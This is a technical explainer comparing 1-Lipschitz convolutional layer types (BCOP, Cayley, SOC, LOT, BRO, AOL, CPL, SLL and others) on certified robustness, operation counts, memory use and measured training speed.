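# 1-Lipschitz layer types compared on speed, memory and certified accuracy

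## What a 1-Lipschitz layer certifies, and which layer types are compared

A 1-Lipschitz layer is a neural-network layer whose outputs for two inputs are never further apart, in Euclidean distance, than the inputs themselves. A network made only of such layers has the same property. This property is useful against adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the class a network predicts. In a 1-Lipschitz network, one forward pass gives a distance within which no perturbation can change the prediction. Since 2019, researchers have published at least ten ways of building these layers, mostly for convolutional networks that classify images, and they differ greatly in the time and memory they need to train and run.

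Two other approaches also give guarantees but require more computation. Formal verification tries to prove that no perturbation of a given size changes the class a trained network assigns to an input. For networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, finding an exact answer is NP-complete, according to the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026). Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote. Its guarantee holds only with high probability, and it requires up to 100,000 evaluations of the network for a single input, according to *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues).

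### How a score gap becomes a safe radius

The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x-x'\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

For a linear map $x \mapsto Mx$, the Lipschitz constant equals the spectral norm $\|M\|_2$, the largest singular value of $M$ and the largest factor by which $M$ stretches any vector. It depends only on the direction that $M$ stretches most, so a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and halves all the others has spectral norm 2. Adding a bias doesn't change the constant, because it shifts every output by the same amount.

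Constants multiply when functions follow one another. Applying the definition twice gives

$$\|g(f(x))-g(f(x'))\| \le \mathrm{Lip}(g)\,\|f(x)-f(x')\| \le \mathrm{Lip}(g)\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)\,\|x-x'\|,$$

so a stack of layers with constant at most 1 again has constant at most 1. The same product gives an upper bound for an ordinary network, but usually one far too large to be of use. Each layer's constant belongs to one direction of maximal stretch, and, as Prach and Lampert (2022) point out in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, those directions typically do not line up from one layer to the next. Sums are less convenient than compositions. Constants add, so a plain skip connection $x + g(x)$ around a 1-Lipschitz $g$ can double a distance, and a 1-Lipschitz network needs a weighted average of the two branches or some special construction.

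The certificate follows in a few lines. Let $F(x)$ be the vector of class scores, $y$ the correct class and $j$ any rival. The difference $F_y - F_j$ is the inner product of $F$ with a vector that has a 1 in position $y$, a −1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a perturbation $\delta$ therefore changes the difference by at most $\sqrt2\,\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\|$, and for a 1-Lipschitz network this is at most $\sqrt2\,\|\delta\|$. Call the score of the correct class minus the highest other score the score gap (papers usually call it the margin). As long as the gap is positive, the prediction stays correct for every perturbation shorter than

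$$\text{radius} = \frac{\text{score gap}}{\sqrt2}.$$

If the network has constant $L$ instead of 1, the denominator becomes $L\sqrt2$.

An image with a gap of 0.5 has a radius of $0.5/1.414 = 0.354$. This certifies the prediction at $36/255 \approx 0.141$ and $72/255 \approx 0.282$, but not at $108/255 \approx 0.424$, which would need a gap of about 0.6. The image may still be safe at 108/255, but the certificate does not prove it.

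A wide gap between class scores does not by itself guarantee robustness. Brau and colleagues plot the scores around one photograph for two classifiers. In a ResNet-56, a standard convolutional network, the gap is 10.2 at the photograph but falls to zero at a distance of about 0.07. In the 1-Lipschitz network, the gap falls slowly, at a rate of at most $\sqrt2$, and the certified radius is about 0.24.

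The certified radius can also be smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary, because the gap may fall more slowly than the permitted rate. Much of the variety among layers comes from this problem. A network whose outputs can change at the full permitted rate gets larger gaps, and its certified radii are closer to the true distances. A network that shrinks distances at every layer is still 1-Lipschitz and its certificates are still correct, but the radii are close to zero.

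### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy at radius $\varepsilon$ is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a proof that no perturbation of Euclidean length up to $\varepsilon$ changes the class. For a 1-Lipschitz network, this is the share of test images classified correctly with a score gap above $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$. It is a lower bound on the share of images that are classified correctly and are in fact robust. The test labels are needed to check correctness, because the certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable, and a network can certify a wrong answer if its score gap is large enough. Clean accuracy is test accuracy without perturbations.

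The usual radii are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. The denominator comes from 8-bit images, whose values run from 0 to 255 before they are scaled to between 0 and 1. A radius of 36/255 allows a change of 36 levels in one colour value of one pixel, or about 0.65 of a level in each of the 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 colour image, the format used in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The required score gaps are almost exactly 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. These radii don't correspond to a threshold of human perception. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, and Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, report results at all three without explaining the choice. The best explanation is convention, since using the same radii makes new results comparable with older ones.

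### Orthogonal layers

A square matrix $Q$ is orthogonal if $Q^\top Q = I$. All its singular values are 1, so it preserves the length of every input and of the gradient passed back through it during training. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) sought this property in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* because a layer with Lipschitz constant 1 can shorten the gradient but never lengthen it, so small reductions accumulate over many layers and the trained network has much smaller slopes than the constraint allows. If the numbers of inputs and outputs differ, the nearest equivalent is a semi-orthogonal matrix. It preserves all lengths if it has at least as many outputs as inputs; otherwise it removes the input's components in some directions and preserves the length of the rest, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in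 Deep Learning*.

Long-established numerical methods can orthogonalize the matrix of a fully connected layer. Convolutions are harder to orthogonalize. A convolution is also a linear map, but its full matrix is enormous, and orthogonalizing the small kernel after reshaping it into a matrix does not make the convolution orthogonal. Researchers have either built a suitable kernel from simple pieces or worked in the Fourier domain, where the problem splits into many small matrices.

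**BCOP** (block convolution orthogonal parameterization), the layer of Li and colleagues, assembles the kernel. Its basic piece is a convolution two pixels wide, $[P \;\; I-P]$, where $P$ is a projection: $P = P^2 = P^\top$. The piece splits the channel vector at every pixel into two perpendicular parts, leaves one part in place and moves the other to the neighbouring pixel. Nothing changes length. Alternating vertical and horizontal pieces, and adding one orthogonal matrix $H$ that mixes the channels, gives a $k \times k$ kernel:

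$$W = H \,\square\, C^{\downarrow}_1 \,\square\, C^{\rightarrow}_1 \,\square \cdots \square\, C^{\downarrow}_{k-1} \,\square\, C^{\rightarrow}_{k-1}.$$

Here each $C^{\downarrow}_i$ is a vertical piece and each $C^{\rightarrow}_i$ a horizontal one, every piece has a projection of its own, and $\square$ stands for convolution with matrices in place of numbers. A 3×3 kernel thus needs five matrices, $2k-1$ in general. Each starts from free parameters and passes through an iteration due to Björck and Bowie,

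$$A_{i+1} = A_i\left(I + \tfrac12\,(I - A_i^\top A_i)\right),$$

which pushes every singular value towards 1; a value of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one step and 0.995 after two. The projections come from $P = RR^\top$, where $R$ has orthonormal columns.

The projections in BCOP have whole-number ranks, so the set of orthogonal convolutions splits into disconnected pieces, and gradient descent cannot move between them. Li and colleagues fix all ranks at half the number of channels. They prove that one connected piece with $2n$ channels then represents every BCOP convolution with $n$ channels, using four times as many parameters. BCOP still cannot represent all two-dimensional orthogonal convolutions.

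**Cayley** layers use a nineteenth-century formula. If $A$ is skew-symmetric, meaning $A^\top = -A$, then

$$Q = (I-A)(I+A)^{-1}$$

is orthogonal: the factors commute, and in the product $Q^\top Q$ they cancel. Any free matrix $B$ supplies a skew-symmetric one through $A = B - B^\top$. Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, extended this to convolutions. After a Fourier transform, a convolution with wrap-around edges acts on each spatial frequency separately, multiplying the channel vector by one small complex matrix. The convolution is orthogonal exactly when each of those matrices preserves lengths, so the layer applies the Cayley formula at every frequency and transforms back. It cannot produce matrices with an eigenvalue of −1, and it does not combine well with strides, because skipping pixels is not invertible. Trockman and Kolter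 instead downsample with an invertible rearrangement of the pixels.

**SOC** replaces the Cayley formula with the exponential. Singla and Feizi proposed it in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* (2021), partly in response to the restrictions of BCOP. For a skew-symmetric convolution kernel $L$ the layer computes

$$\exp(L)(x) = x + L \star x + \frac{L \star^2 x}{2!} + \frac{L \star^3 x}{3!} + \cdots,$$

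where $\star^k$ means applying the convolution $k$ times. The exponential of a skew-symmetric map is orthogonal because its transpose is also its inverse. In practice the layer cuts the series off, after 5 terms in training and 12 at inference, and rescales $L$ beforehand so that the terms shrink quickly. The sum acts on the input directly, so SOC has no finished kernel to store after training. It is also more closely related to Cayley than the formulas suggest. Meunier and colleagues show that both solve the differential equation $dx/dt = Ax$: SOC approximates the exact solution, and Cayley is what the midpoint rule gives.

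**LOT** (layer-wise orthogonal training) takes an arbitrary matrix $V$ of full rank and removes its stretching:

$$Q = V\,(V^\top V)^{-1/2}.$$

Like Cayley, it does this separately at each frequency. The inverse square root comes from ten rounds of a Newton iteration on two matrices, with $Y_0 = V^\top V$ and $Z_0 = I$:

$$Y_{i+1} = \tfrac12\, Y_i\,(3I - Z_iY_i), \qquad Z_{i+1} = \tfrac12\,(3I - Z_iY_i)\,Z_i.$$

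With suitable scaling of $V$, it is $Z_i$ that tends to $(V^\top V)^{-1/2}$, while $Y_i$ tends to the ordinary square root.

**BRO** (block reflector orthogonal layer) is the newest of the five. It again works frequency by frequency and uses

$$Q = I - 2\,\theta\,(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1}\theta^\top.$$

The matrix after the 2 is the projection onto the space spanned by the columns of $\theta$. The layer flips the sign of everything in that space and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. $\theta$ must have fewer columns than rows, because the columns of a square invertible $\theta$ would span the whole space, and $Q$ would be $-I$ whatever the parameters. Computing $Q$ requires inverting $\theta^\top\theta$ but no iteration.

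### Almost-orthogonal layers

The almost-orthogonal Lipschitz layer, or **AOL**, gives up exact orthogonality for a cheap closed formula. Prach and Lampert take a free matrix $P$ and rescale its columns:

$$W = PD, \qquad D_{ii} = \Big(\sum_j \big|P^\top P\big|_{ij}\Big)^{-1/2}.$$

The proof that $\|W\|_2 \le 1$ needs only the inequality $2ab \le a^2 + b^2$. It implies that for any symmetric matrix $M$ and vector $w$,

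$$w^\top M w \;\le\; \sum_i \Big(\sum_j |M_{ij}|\Big)\, w_i^2 .$$

With $M = P^\top P$ and $w = Dv$, the row sums cancel against the $D_{ii}^2$, so $\|Wv\|^2 \le \|v\|^2$. For a convolution, the layer computes one factor per input channel by convolving the kernel with itself, and the amount of computation this takes does not depend on image size.

A small example shows what "almost" means. Let $P$ have rows $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$. Then $P^\top P$ has rows $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, the row sums are 2 and 3, and AOL multiplies the columns of $P$ by 0.707 and 0.577. The resulting matrix has singular values 1 and 0.41, so it is 1-Lipschitz but shrinks vectors in one direction to less than half their length. If the columns of $P$ had been perpendicular, both singular values would have been 1.

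Training pushes the matrix towards orthogonality. When its columns are far from perpendicular, its outputs cover a smaller range, which makes large score gaps harder to reach and raises the loss. Araujo and colleagues also show that, among all diagonal rescalings that satisfy the kind of row-sum condition AOL relies on, AOL's choice brings the matrix nearest to orthogonality.

### Normalization and the power method

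The most direct way to make a layer 1-Lipschitz is to divide its weights by their spectral norm, $W/\|W\|_2$. The division must be part of training. If it is done only afterward, the factors multiply across layers and make the scores nearly equal, which ruins the network. Division also doesn't bring the smaller singular values up to 1. The matrix in the example above has singular values 1.618 and 0.618, which become 1 and 0.38, slightly worse than with AOL.

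The exact spectral norm of a large layer is expensive, and normalization-based layers estimate it with the power method. Starting from some vector $u$, the method alternates

$$v \leftarrow \frac{Wu}{\|Wu\|}, \qquad u \leftarrow \frac{W^\top v}{\|W^\top v\|},$$

and takes $v^\top W u$ as the estimate. Each round enlarges the component along the direction of greatest stretch relative to all the others, and the error shrinks geometrically, faster the further the largest singular value stands above the second. Weights change little between training steps, so a layer can keep its vector from one step to the next and do a single round each time. Meunier and colleagues do this and run 100 rounds before evaluation.

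The estimate approaches the true spectral norm from below. For the example matrix, starting from $u = (1, 0)$, it is 1.414 after one round and 1.612 after two, against a true value of 1.618. Dividing the matrix by 1.414 would leave a layer with spectral norm 1.14, and a certificate computed as if this layer were 1-Lipschitz would give too large a radius. The error becomes negligible if the estimate is run to convergence, but the guarantee for a normalized layer still depends on that convergence, whereas AOL's guarantee follows from an inequality that holds for every $P$.

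Globally-Robust Neural Networks, or **GloRo**, use the same estimates for the whole network rather than to constrain each layer. They multiply the layers' estimated norms into one constant $L$ and use it in the training loss and the certificate, which becomes the score gap divided by $L\sqrt2$. Dividing all scores by $L$ would give a 1-Lipschitz network with the same certificates.

### SDP-based layers

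The layers described so far are linear and leave the activation to a separate step. **CPL**, the convex potential layer of Meunier and colleagues, contains its own:

$$h(x) = x - \frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\, W\,\sigma(W^\top x + b),$$

where $\sigma$ is usually ReLU. The subtracted term is the gradient of a convex function, so the layer takes one step of gradient descent, and on a smooth convex function a step that is not too long never moves two points further apart. The factor in front of $W$ is the longest step with that guarantee. In one dimension, with $W = 1$ and $b = 0$, the layer is $x - 2\max(x, 0)$, which equals $-|x|$. It folds the line at zero and has a slope of size 1 everywhere else.

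Araujo and colleagues found a single condition behind this layer and several others. Suppose $T$ is an invertible diagonal matrix such that $T - W^\top W$ has no negative eigenvalues, which mathematicians write as $W^\top W \preceq T$. Then both

$$g(x) = W T^{-1/2} x + b \qquad \text{and} \qquad h(x) = x - 2\,W T^{-1} \sigma(W^\top x + b)$$

are 1-Lipschitz, the second for ReLU, tanh or sigmoid. Conditions of this form are the subject of semidefinite programming, hence the name SDP-based. Setting $T = \|W\|_2^2\, I$ in $g$ gives spectral normalization. Requiring $W^\top W = T = I$ gives an orthogonal layer, and taking the row sums of $|W^\top W|$ gives AOL. The choice $T = \|W\|_2^2\, I$ in $h$ gives CPL.

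Their own layer, **SLL** (SDP-based Lipschitz layer), uses $h$ with AOL-like row sums and extra learnable weights $q_i > 0$:

$$h(x) = x - 2\,W\,\mathrm{diag}\Big(\sum_j |W^\top W|_{ij}\,\frac{q_j}{q_i}\Big)^{-1} \sigma(W^\top x + b).$$

With all $q_i$ equal it uses exactly AOL's scaling. The additional weights let training look for a less wasteful bound.

CPL has features of both SLL and spectral normalization. The same theorem covers CPL and SLL, and both have a built-in skip connection. But Araujo and colleagues describe CPL as the "residual version" of spectral normalization, and it also divides by a power-method estimate. If that estimate is too low, the step is too long. SLL avoids this problem because its scaling is a closed formula.

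**Sandwich**, due to Wang and Manchester, places the activation between two matrices and has no skip connection. Brau and colleagues give it in the shortened form $A^\top\sigma(Bx+b)$. The full layer is

$$h(x) = \sqrt2\,A^\top \Psi\,\sigma\big(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1} B x + b\big), \qquad AA^\top + BB^\top = I,$$

with $\Psi$ a learnable diagonal matrix of positive numbers. The constraint ties the two matrices together: where $A$ is large, $B$ has to be small. The factors of $\sqrt2$ matter, since without them the constant of the layer could never exceed one half. To satisfy the constraint, the layer uses a Cayley transform for rectangular matrices, which *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) writes out. It splits a tall matrix into a square block $U$ and a remainder $V$, forms $Z = U - U^\top + V^\top V$, and stacks $(I+Z)^{-1}(I-Z)$ on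 top of $-2V(I+Z)^{-1}$. The columns of the result are orthonormal, and $A$ and $B$ are transposed blocks of it.

### MaxMin in place of ReLU

ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, so it never breaks the guarantee. The trouble is what it discards. It sets negative values to zero, and along with them their gradient, which undoes the work of an orthogonal layer. MaxMin, the usual replacement, takes channels in pairs and outputs the larger value first and the smaller second:

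$$(a, b) \mapsto (\max(a,b),\, \min(a,b)).$$

It only reorders the numbers, and reordering preserves length. GroupSort is the general version, which sorts larger groups.

The absolute value function shows the difference between MaxMin and ReLU. Mapping $x$ to $(x, -x)/\sqrt2$, applying MaxMin, and taking the inner product with $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$ gives $|x|$, and every step is 1-Lipschitz. Replacing MaxMin with ReLU and the final vector with $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ gives $|x|/2$. This one activation loses half of the permitted slope, and in a classifier a smaller slope means a smaller gap between scores. Anil and colleagues, who introduced GroupSort in 2019, proved that ReLU networks with norm-constrained weights cannot represent the absolute value while preserving the gradient.

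CPL and SLL are exceptions because their skip connection carries the rest of the signal. This is how the ReLU in the earlier one-dimensional CPL example produces $-|x|$ at full slope. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem by Murari and colleagues that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a compact set. MaxMin could not replace ReLU inside these layers, because the proof for $h$ requires an activation that acts on each value separately with a slope between 0 and 1, and MaxMin sorts values instead. It can be used between the layers, though, and Prach and colleagues alternate CPL and SLL with MaxMin in their comparison.

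### Why published scores are not a ranking of layers

Nearly every paper that introduces one of these layers reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same radii, but those figures are not a reliable ranking of the layers because the networks differ greatly in size and training time. In a table from Araujo and colleagues, the networks range from 2.3 million to 236 million parameters, and one epoch (one pass through the training images) takes between 6 and 163 seconds. The number of epochs also varies, since Meunier and colleagues trained for 200 and Araujo and colleagues for 1,000. At the epoch times in the table, the largest CPL network trained for about 9 hours and the largest SLL network, with the same number of parameters, for about 29. Some of the difference between their scores may come from the layer, but the table doesn't show how much.

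The training objective also varies between papers. To encourage a wider gap between the correct class's score and the others, a loss can subtract an offset from the correct class's score. It can also divide the scores by a temperature. The SLL paper used an offset of about 2.1 and a temperature of 0.25, and the CPL paper set its margin parameter to 0.7. With any layer type, these settings trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy at large radii. Some entries also use a modified last layer or a different activation, and several later papers add images generated by diffusion models to the training data.

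Brau and colleagues do not rank the constructions, arguing that the best choice depends on memory, computing budget, architecture and target radius. For a systematic comparison, they refer readers to Prach and colleagues, who tested seven of the layers (BCOP, Cayley, SOC, LOT, AOL, CPL and SLL) in the same architecture with the same loss and optimizer, and trained each for the same number of hours on the same type of processor.

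## Operation counts: what each layer should cost

A layer's running time depends on the hardware and the quality of the code, but its number of arithmetic operations follows from its formula. Prach and colleagues calculated this number, and the memory needed in training, for each of the seven layers they compared. The *Technical Appendix of “1-Lipschitz Layers Compared”* explains where the terms come from.

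The analysis separates work on the input, which grows with the number of images, from work on the weights. The work on the weights, called the weight transformation here, turns free parameters into weights that satisfy the constraint. The layer performs it once per training step, however many images the step uses, and has to repeat it at the next step because the parameters have changed.

Suppose a training step processes a batch of $b$ images, each with $s \times s$ positions and $c$ channels, and the layer has a $k \times k$ kernel and as many output channels as input channels. An ordinary convolution produces $bs^2c$ output values, and each is a sum over $c$ channels and $k^2$ positions. The cost is therefore

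$$C = b\,s^2c^2k^2$$

multiply-adds, where one multiply-add is a multiplication followed by an addition. Let $M = bs^2c$ be the size of the input, $P = c^2k^2$ the number of kernel weights, and $t$ the number of rounds in methods that iterate. The table below gives the leading terms. The row for BRO comes from Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, who use the same notation. Their $\kappa$, a number between 0 and 1, is the width of BRO's matrix $\theta$ as a share of its height.

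| Layer | Input: multiply-adds | Input: memory | Weights: multiply-adds | Weights: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard convolution | $C$ | $M$ | none | $P$ |
| AOL | $C$ | $M$ | $c^3k^4$ | $5P$ |
| BCOP | $C$ | $M$ | $c^3kt + c^3k^3$ | $c^2kt + c^2k^3$ |
| Cayley | $bs^2c^2$ | $2.5M$ | $s^2c^3$ | $1.5\,s^2c^2$ |
| LOT | $bs^2c^2$ | $3M$ | $4s^2c^3t$ | $4s^2c^2t$ |
| BRO | $bs^2c^2$ | $2.5M$ | $\kappa s^2c^3$ | $2s^2c^2$ |
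| CPL | $2C$ | $3M$ | $s^2c^2k^2$ | $P + s^2c$ |
| SLL | $2C$ | $3M$ | $c^3k^4$ | $5P$ |
| SOC | $Ct$ | $Mt$ | $c^2k^2t'$ | $P$ |

For SOC, $t'$ is the number of rounds in a separate procedure that bounds the kernel's norm. The memory columns count stored numbers, including the intermediate results that training keeps for the backward pass. The forward and backward passes need the same number of operations up to a constant factor, so including the backward pass multiplies the operation count by a constant. Constant factors in the table are approximate. Where a method's paper and its released code differed, Prach and colleagues based their counts on the code.

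### Where the terms come from

AOL's operations on the weights come from convolving the kernel with itself to obtain the row sums. Each of the $k^2$ positions in one copy is paired with each of the $k^2$ positions in the other, and each pair requires a product of two $c \times c$ matrices. Each product takes $c^3$ multiply-adds, so the total is $c^3k^4$. The result has $(2k-1)^2$ positions, a little under $4k^2$, which together with the kernel itself accounts for the memory figure of about five kernels. Going from a 3×3 to a 5×5 kernel multiplies the operation count of the layer's convolution by 2.8 and that of AOL's rescaling by 7.7. SLL uses the same kind of row sums and needs the same number of operations on its weights.

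BCOP orthogonalizes $2k-1$ matrices with $t$ Björck–Bowie rounds each, which gives the term $c^3kt$. It then joins $2(k-1)$ two-pixel pieces into one kernel. By the formula in *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures*, each join takes at most about $2c^3k^2$ multiply-adds, so the joins together take on the order of $c^3k^3$. These counts are for the layer's original width. *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* assumes twice that width to make up for BCOP's disconnected components, which would make both terms eight times as large.

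Cayley, LOT and BRO pad the kernel to the size of the image and apply a Fourier transform, which leaves one $c \times c$ matrix for each of $s^2$ frequencies, so the count doesn't depend on the kernel size. Prach and colleagues also leave out the Fourier transforms, because they take less computation than the matrix products when $c > \log_2 s$, which holds for practically any network. Because the kernel is real, half the frequencies determine the other half, so Cayley has to orthogonalize only $\tfrac12 s^2$ matrices. Each requires an inversion and a multiplication, at roughly $c^3$ operations apiece, for a total of about $s^2c^3$. LOT instead runs $t$ Newton rounds, each with $4s^2$ matrix products according to the appendix.

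BRO uses the same symmetry as Cayley but inverts a smaller matrix, with $\kappa c$ rows. Its most expensive step at each frequency is a product that takes $\kappa c^3$ multiply-adds. Lai and colleagues use $\kappa$ between 1/8 and 1/2, so by this count BRO needs two to eight times fewer operations on the weights than Cayley. The saving over LOT is a factor of $4t/\kappa$, which is 80 with ten Newton rounds and $\kappa = 1/2$. BRO needs slightly more memory than Cayley because it keeps two matrix products for the backward pass instead of one.

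CPL and SLL apply two convolutions to the input, one before their built-in activation and one after it. CPL's power method passes a single image-sized vector through the convolution and back, which takes about as much computation as convolving one extra image. SOC does nearly all its computation on the input. It repeats the convolution $t$ times for the whole batch and stores each result, so both of its input columns contain $t$.

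Two constructions are missing from the table. An ordinary convolution normalized by the power method would need one convolution instead of CPL's two, plus the same computation on the weights. The convolutional form of Sandwich needs two Fourier transforms and two inverse transforms per layer, and it has about twice as many parameters as most other layers of the same width.

### Two convolutions of equal cost

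A typical convolutional network halves the image side at each stage and doubles the number of channels. Take a batch of 256 images and 3×3 kernels. An early layer with $s = 32$ and $c = 64$ and a late layer with $s = 4$ and $c = 512$ both need

$$256 \cdot 32^2 \cdot 64^2 \cdot 9 \;=\; 256 \cdot 4^2 \cdot 512^2 \cdot 9 \;\approx\; 9.7 \text{ billion}$$

multiply-adds for an ordinary convolution. The weight transformations do not balance in this way. The next table applies the formulas to both layers, in billions of multiply-adds for one forward pass in training. It assumes three Björck–Bowie rounds for BCOP, which the *Technical Appendix* describes as often sufficient in training, ten Newton rounds for LOT, five repetitions for SOC and $\kappa = 1/2$ for BRO.

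| Layer | Input, either layer | Weights, early layer | Weights, late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 9.7 | 0.02 | 10.9 |
| BCOP | 9.7 | 0.01 | 4.8 |
| Cayley | 1.1 | 0.27 | 2.1 |
| LOT | 1.1 | 10.7 | 86 |
| BRO | 1.1 | 0.13 | 1.1 |
| CPL | 19.3 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| SLL | 19.3 | 0.02 | 10.9 |
| SOC | 48.3 | negligible | negligible |

AOL's rescaling is almost free in the early layer and costs more than the convolution in the late one. Dividing its weight cost by $C$ shows why:

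$$\frac{c^3k^4}{b\,s^2c^2k^2} = \frac{c\,k^2}{b\,s^2}.$$

Each time the channels double and the side halves, this ratio grows eightfold. For LOT the ratio is $4ct/(bk^2)$. The image side cancels, so the ratio only doubles from one stage to the next, but it starts much higher. In the early layer, LOT's weight transformation already takes slightly more operations than an ordinary convolution.

Widening the whole network has a similar effect. Doubling the number of channels quadruples the operation count of an ordinary convolution, and also of CPL and SOC, whose counts contain no $c^3$ term. For all the other layers, the number of operations on the weights grows eightfold. SOC needs many operations even in a small network, but its count relative to an ordinary convolution stays the same as the network grows.

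Both ratios have the batch size in the denominator because a larger batch spreads the weight transformation over more images. Prach and colleagues used batches of 64 images for their highest-resolution dataset. At that size, AOL's rescaling in the late layer would take 4.5 times as many operations as the convolution.

### Memory during training

The largest network in the comparison by Prach and colleagues starts with 128 channels and has five blocks of five convolutions each. The image side halves and the channels double from block to block, so the product $sc$ is the same everywhere, and with it LOT's memory per layer. In the first block, ten Newton rounds leave

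$$4 s^2c^2t = 4 \cdot 32^2 \cdot 128^2 \cdot 10 \approx 671 \text{ million}$$

intermediate numbers, or about 2.7 GB at 32 bits each. Over 25 layers this comes to about 67 GB before any activations. The last five convolutions have 1×1 kernels, for which every frequency has the same matrix, and code that exploited this would still need about 54 GB for the other twenty. Lai and colleagues report that LOT's authors recommend 64-bit precision, which would double these figures. In practice the largest LOT network did not fit into 80 GB.

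A smaller batch would hardly reduce LOT's memory use. At 256 images, LOT's work on the input adds only about 4 GB to the 67 GB, and only that part shrinks with the batch. SOC, by contrast, needs about 6.5 GB for its repeated convolutions across the same 25 layers, and halving the batch halves that. Cayley's weight memory is about 0.1 GB per layer, because it has no iterations to store.

Fourier-based layers need more memory as images get larger. At 224×224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, a single LOT layer with 64 channels would need about 33 GB for its Newton rounds. An AOL layer with the same kernel size and number of channels needs under 1 MB of weight memory, since that memory doesn't depend on image size.

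### Which costs disappear after training

The weights no longer change after training, so the network can run the weight transformation once, store the result and reuse it for every input. Brau and colleagues describe this caching as a main advantage of layers that compute constrained weights from free parameters. It removes everything in the first table's two weight columns except the stored weights themselves. AOL and BCOP then need exactly as much computation and memory as an ordinary convolution, because both end up with a $k \times k$ kernel.

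CPL and SLL can store their scaling factors but still need two convolutions per input, because the activation between the convolutions prevents them from being merged into one.

SOC has almost nothing to cache, because it repeats its convolutions for every input. It also uses 12 terms at inference instead of 5, which raises its forward pass in the example above from about 48 billion multiply-adds to 116 billion. Merging the series into a single kernel in advance would increase the count further. Each additional convolution with a 3×3 kernel adds two pixels to the merged kernel's width and height, so twelve repetitions would produce a 25×25 kernel. That kernel takes 625 multiplications per position and pair of channels, against 12 × 9 = 108 for the repeated small kernel.

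The Fourier-based layers have a similar problem. They can cache their orthogonal matrices, but transforming these back to the spatial domain would give a kernel as large as the image. In the early layer of the example, a 32×32 kernel would require about 1.1 trillion multiply-adds. As Brau and colleagues explain, these layers therefore stay in the frequency domain and compute one Fourier transform and one inverse transform for every input, even after training.

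At inference, most layers store $M + P$ numbers, like an ordinary convolution. According to the appendix, Cayley stores $M + \tfrac12 s^2c^2$ and LOT stores $M + s^2c^2$. In the network with 128 initial channels, the 25 ordinary kernels contain about 84 million weights, or 0.33 GB, while LOT's matrices for the same layers would take about 1.7 GB.

### What the counts leave out

By these counts, Cayley should train faster than an ordinary convolution. It needs about 1.3 billion multiply-adds in the early layer and 3.2 billion in the late one, against 9.7 billion for the convolution. But Prach and colleagues found it among the slowest layers to train, which they attribute to the $s^2c^3$ term. The worked example suggests that this term is not the whole explanation at these sizes. Part of the difference is that Fourier-based layers use complex numbers, and the table counts each complex multiplication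 once, although the standard method uses four real ones. Correcting for this raises Cayley's late layer to about 13 billion, above the ordinary convolution, but its early layer stays below.

The baseline convolution is also faster than its operation count implies. For small kernels, PyTorch, the software library Prach and colleagues used, can replace the direct calculation with the Winograd algorithm, which they describe as up to 2.5 times faster. Graphics processors also carry out many multiplications at once, so doubling the work in a small layer may add little time if part of the processor was idle. The counts also exclude activations and parameter updates, which take time too.

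Parallel hardware helps less when each step needs the result of the one before. LOT's Newton rounds and BCOP's Björck–Bowie rounds both have to run in order. BCOP's original code also joined its small pieces one at a time in nested loops. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme* replaces the loops with a single convolution call and joins the pieces in pairs, so the number of successive joins grows logarithmically rather than linearly with kernel size. These and other code changes cut the extra time over an unconstrained network by a factor of eight in realistic settings, but left the underlying construction the same.

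The counts can be too low when a layer pads its input. Lai and colleagues follow LOT in adding a border of zeros before the Fourier transform, so that opposite edges of the image do not influence each other. For a 3×3 kernel the border is one pixel wide. This makes little difference on a 32×32 image, but a 4×4 image becomes 6×6 and has 36 frequencies where the formula assumes 16. In the late layer, BRO and LOT then need 2.25 times as many multiply-adds for their weights as the table shows, or about 193 billion for LOT.

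The formulas also assume that a layer keeps the resolution and the number of channels unchanged. Layers that downsample by rearranging pixels turn each 2×2 patch into channels, which gives the convolution four times as many input channels. According to *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme*, this multiplies the weight computation that grows with the cube of the channel count by $4^3 = 64$, so a few downsampling layers can account for much of a network's weight computation.

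## Measured training time, inference speed and memory

Prach and colleagues put all seven layers into the same convolutional network and timed them on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. They averaged the time for a forward pass, backward pass and parameter update over 100 batches, then calculated how many epochs would fit into two hours. The network comes in four sizes, XS, S, M and L, which start with 16, 32, 64 and 128 channels and have from 1.6 million to 100 million parameters. The *Technical Appendix* lists the epoch counts for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 256 images per batch. The last two columns below convert some of these counts into seconds.

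| Layer | XS: epochs in 2 h | S | M | L | XS: seconds per epoch | L: seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | 836 | 797 | 522 | 194 | 8.6 | 37 |
| AOL | 837 | 763 | 367 | 83 | 8.6 | 87 |
| SLL | 735 | 703 | 353 | 79 | 9.8 | 91 |
| SOC | 371 | 336 | 201 | 77 | 19 | 94 |
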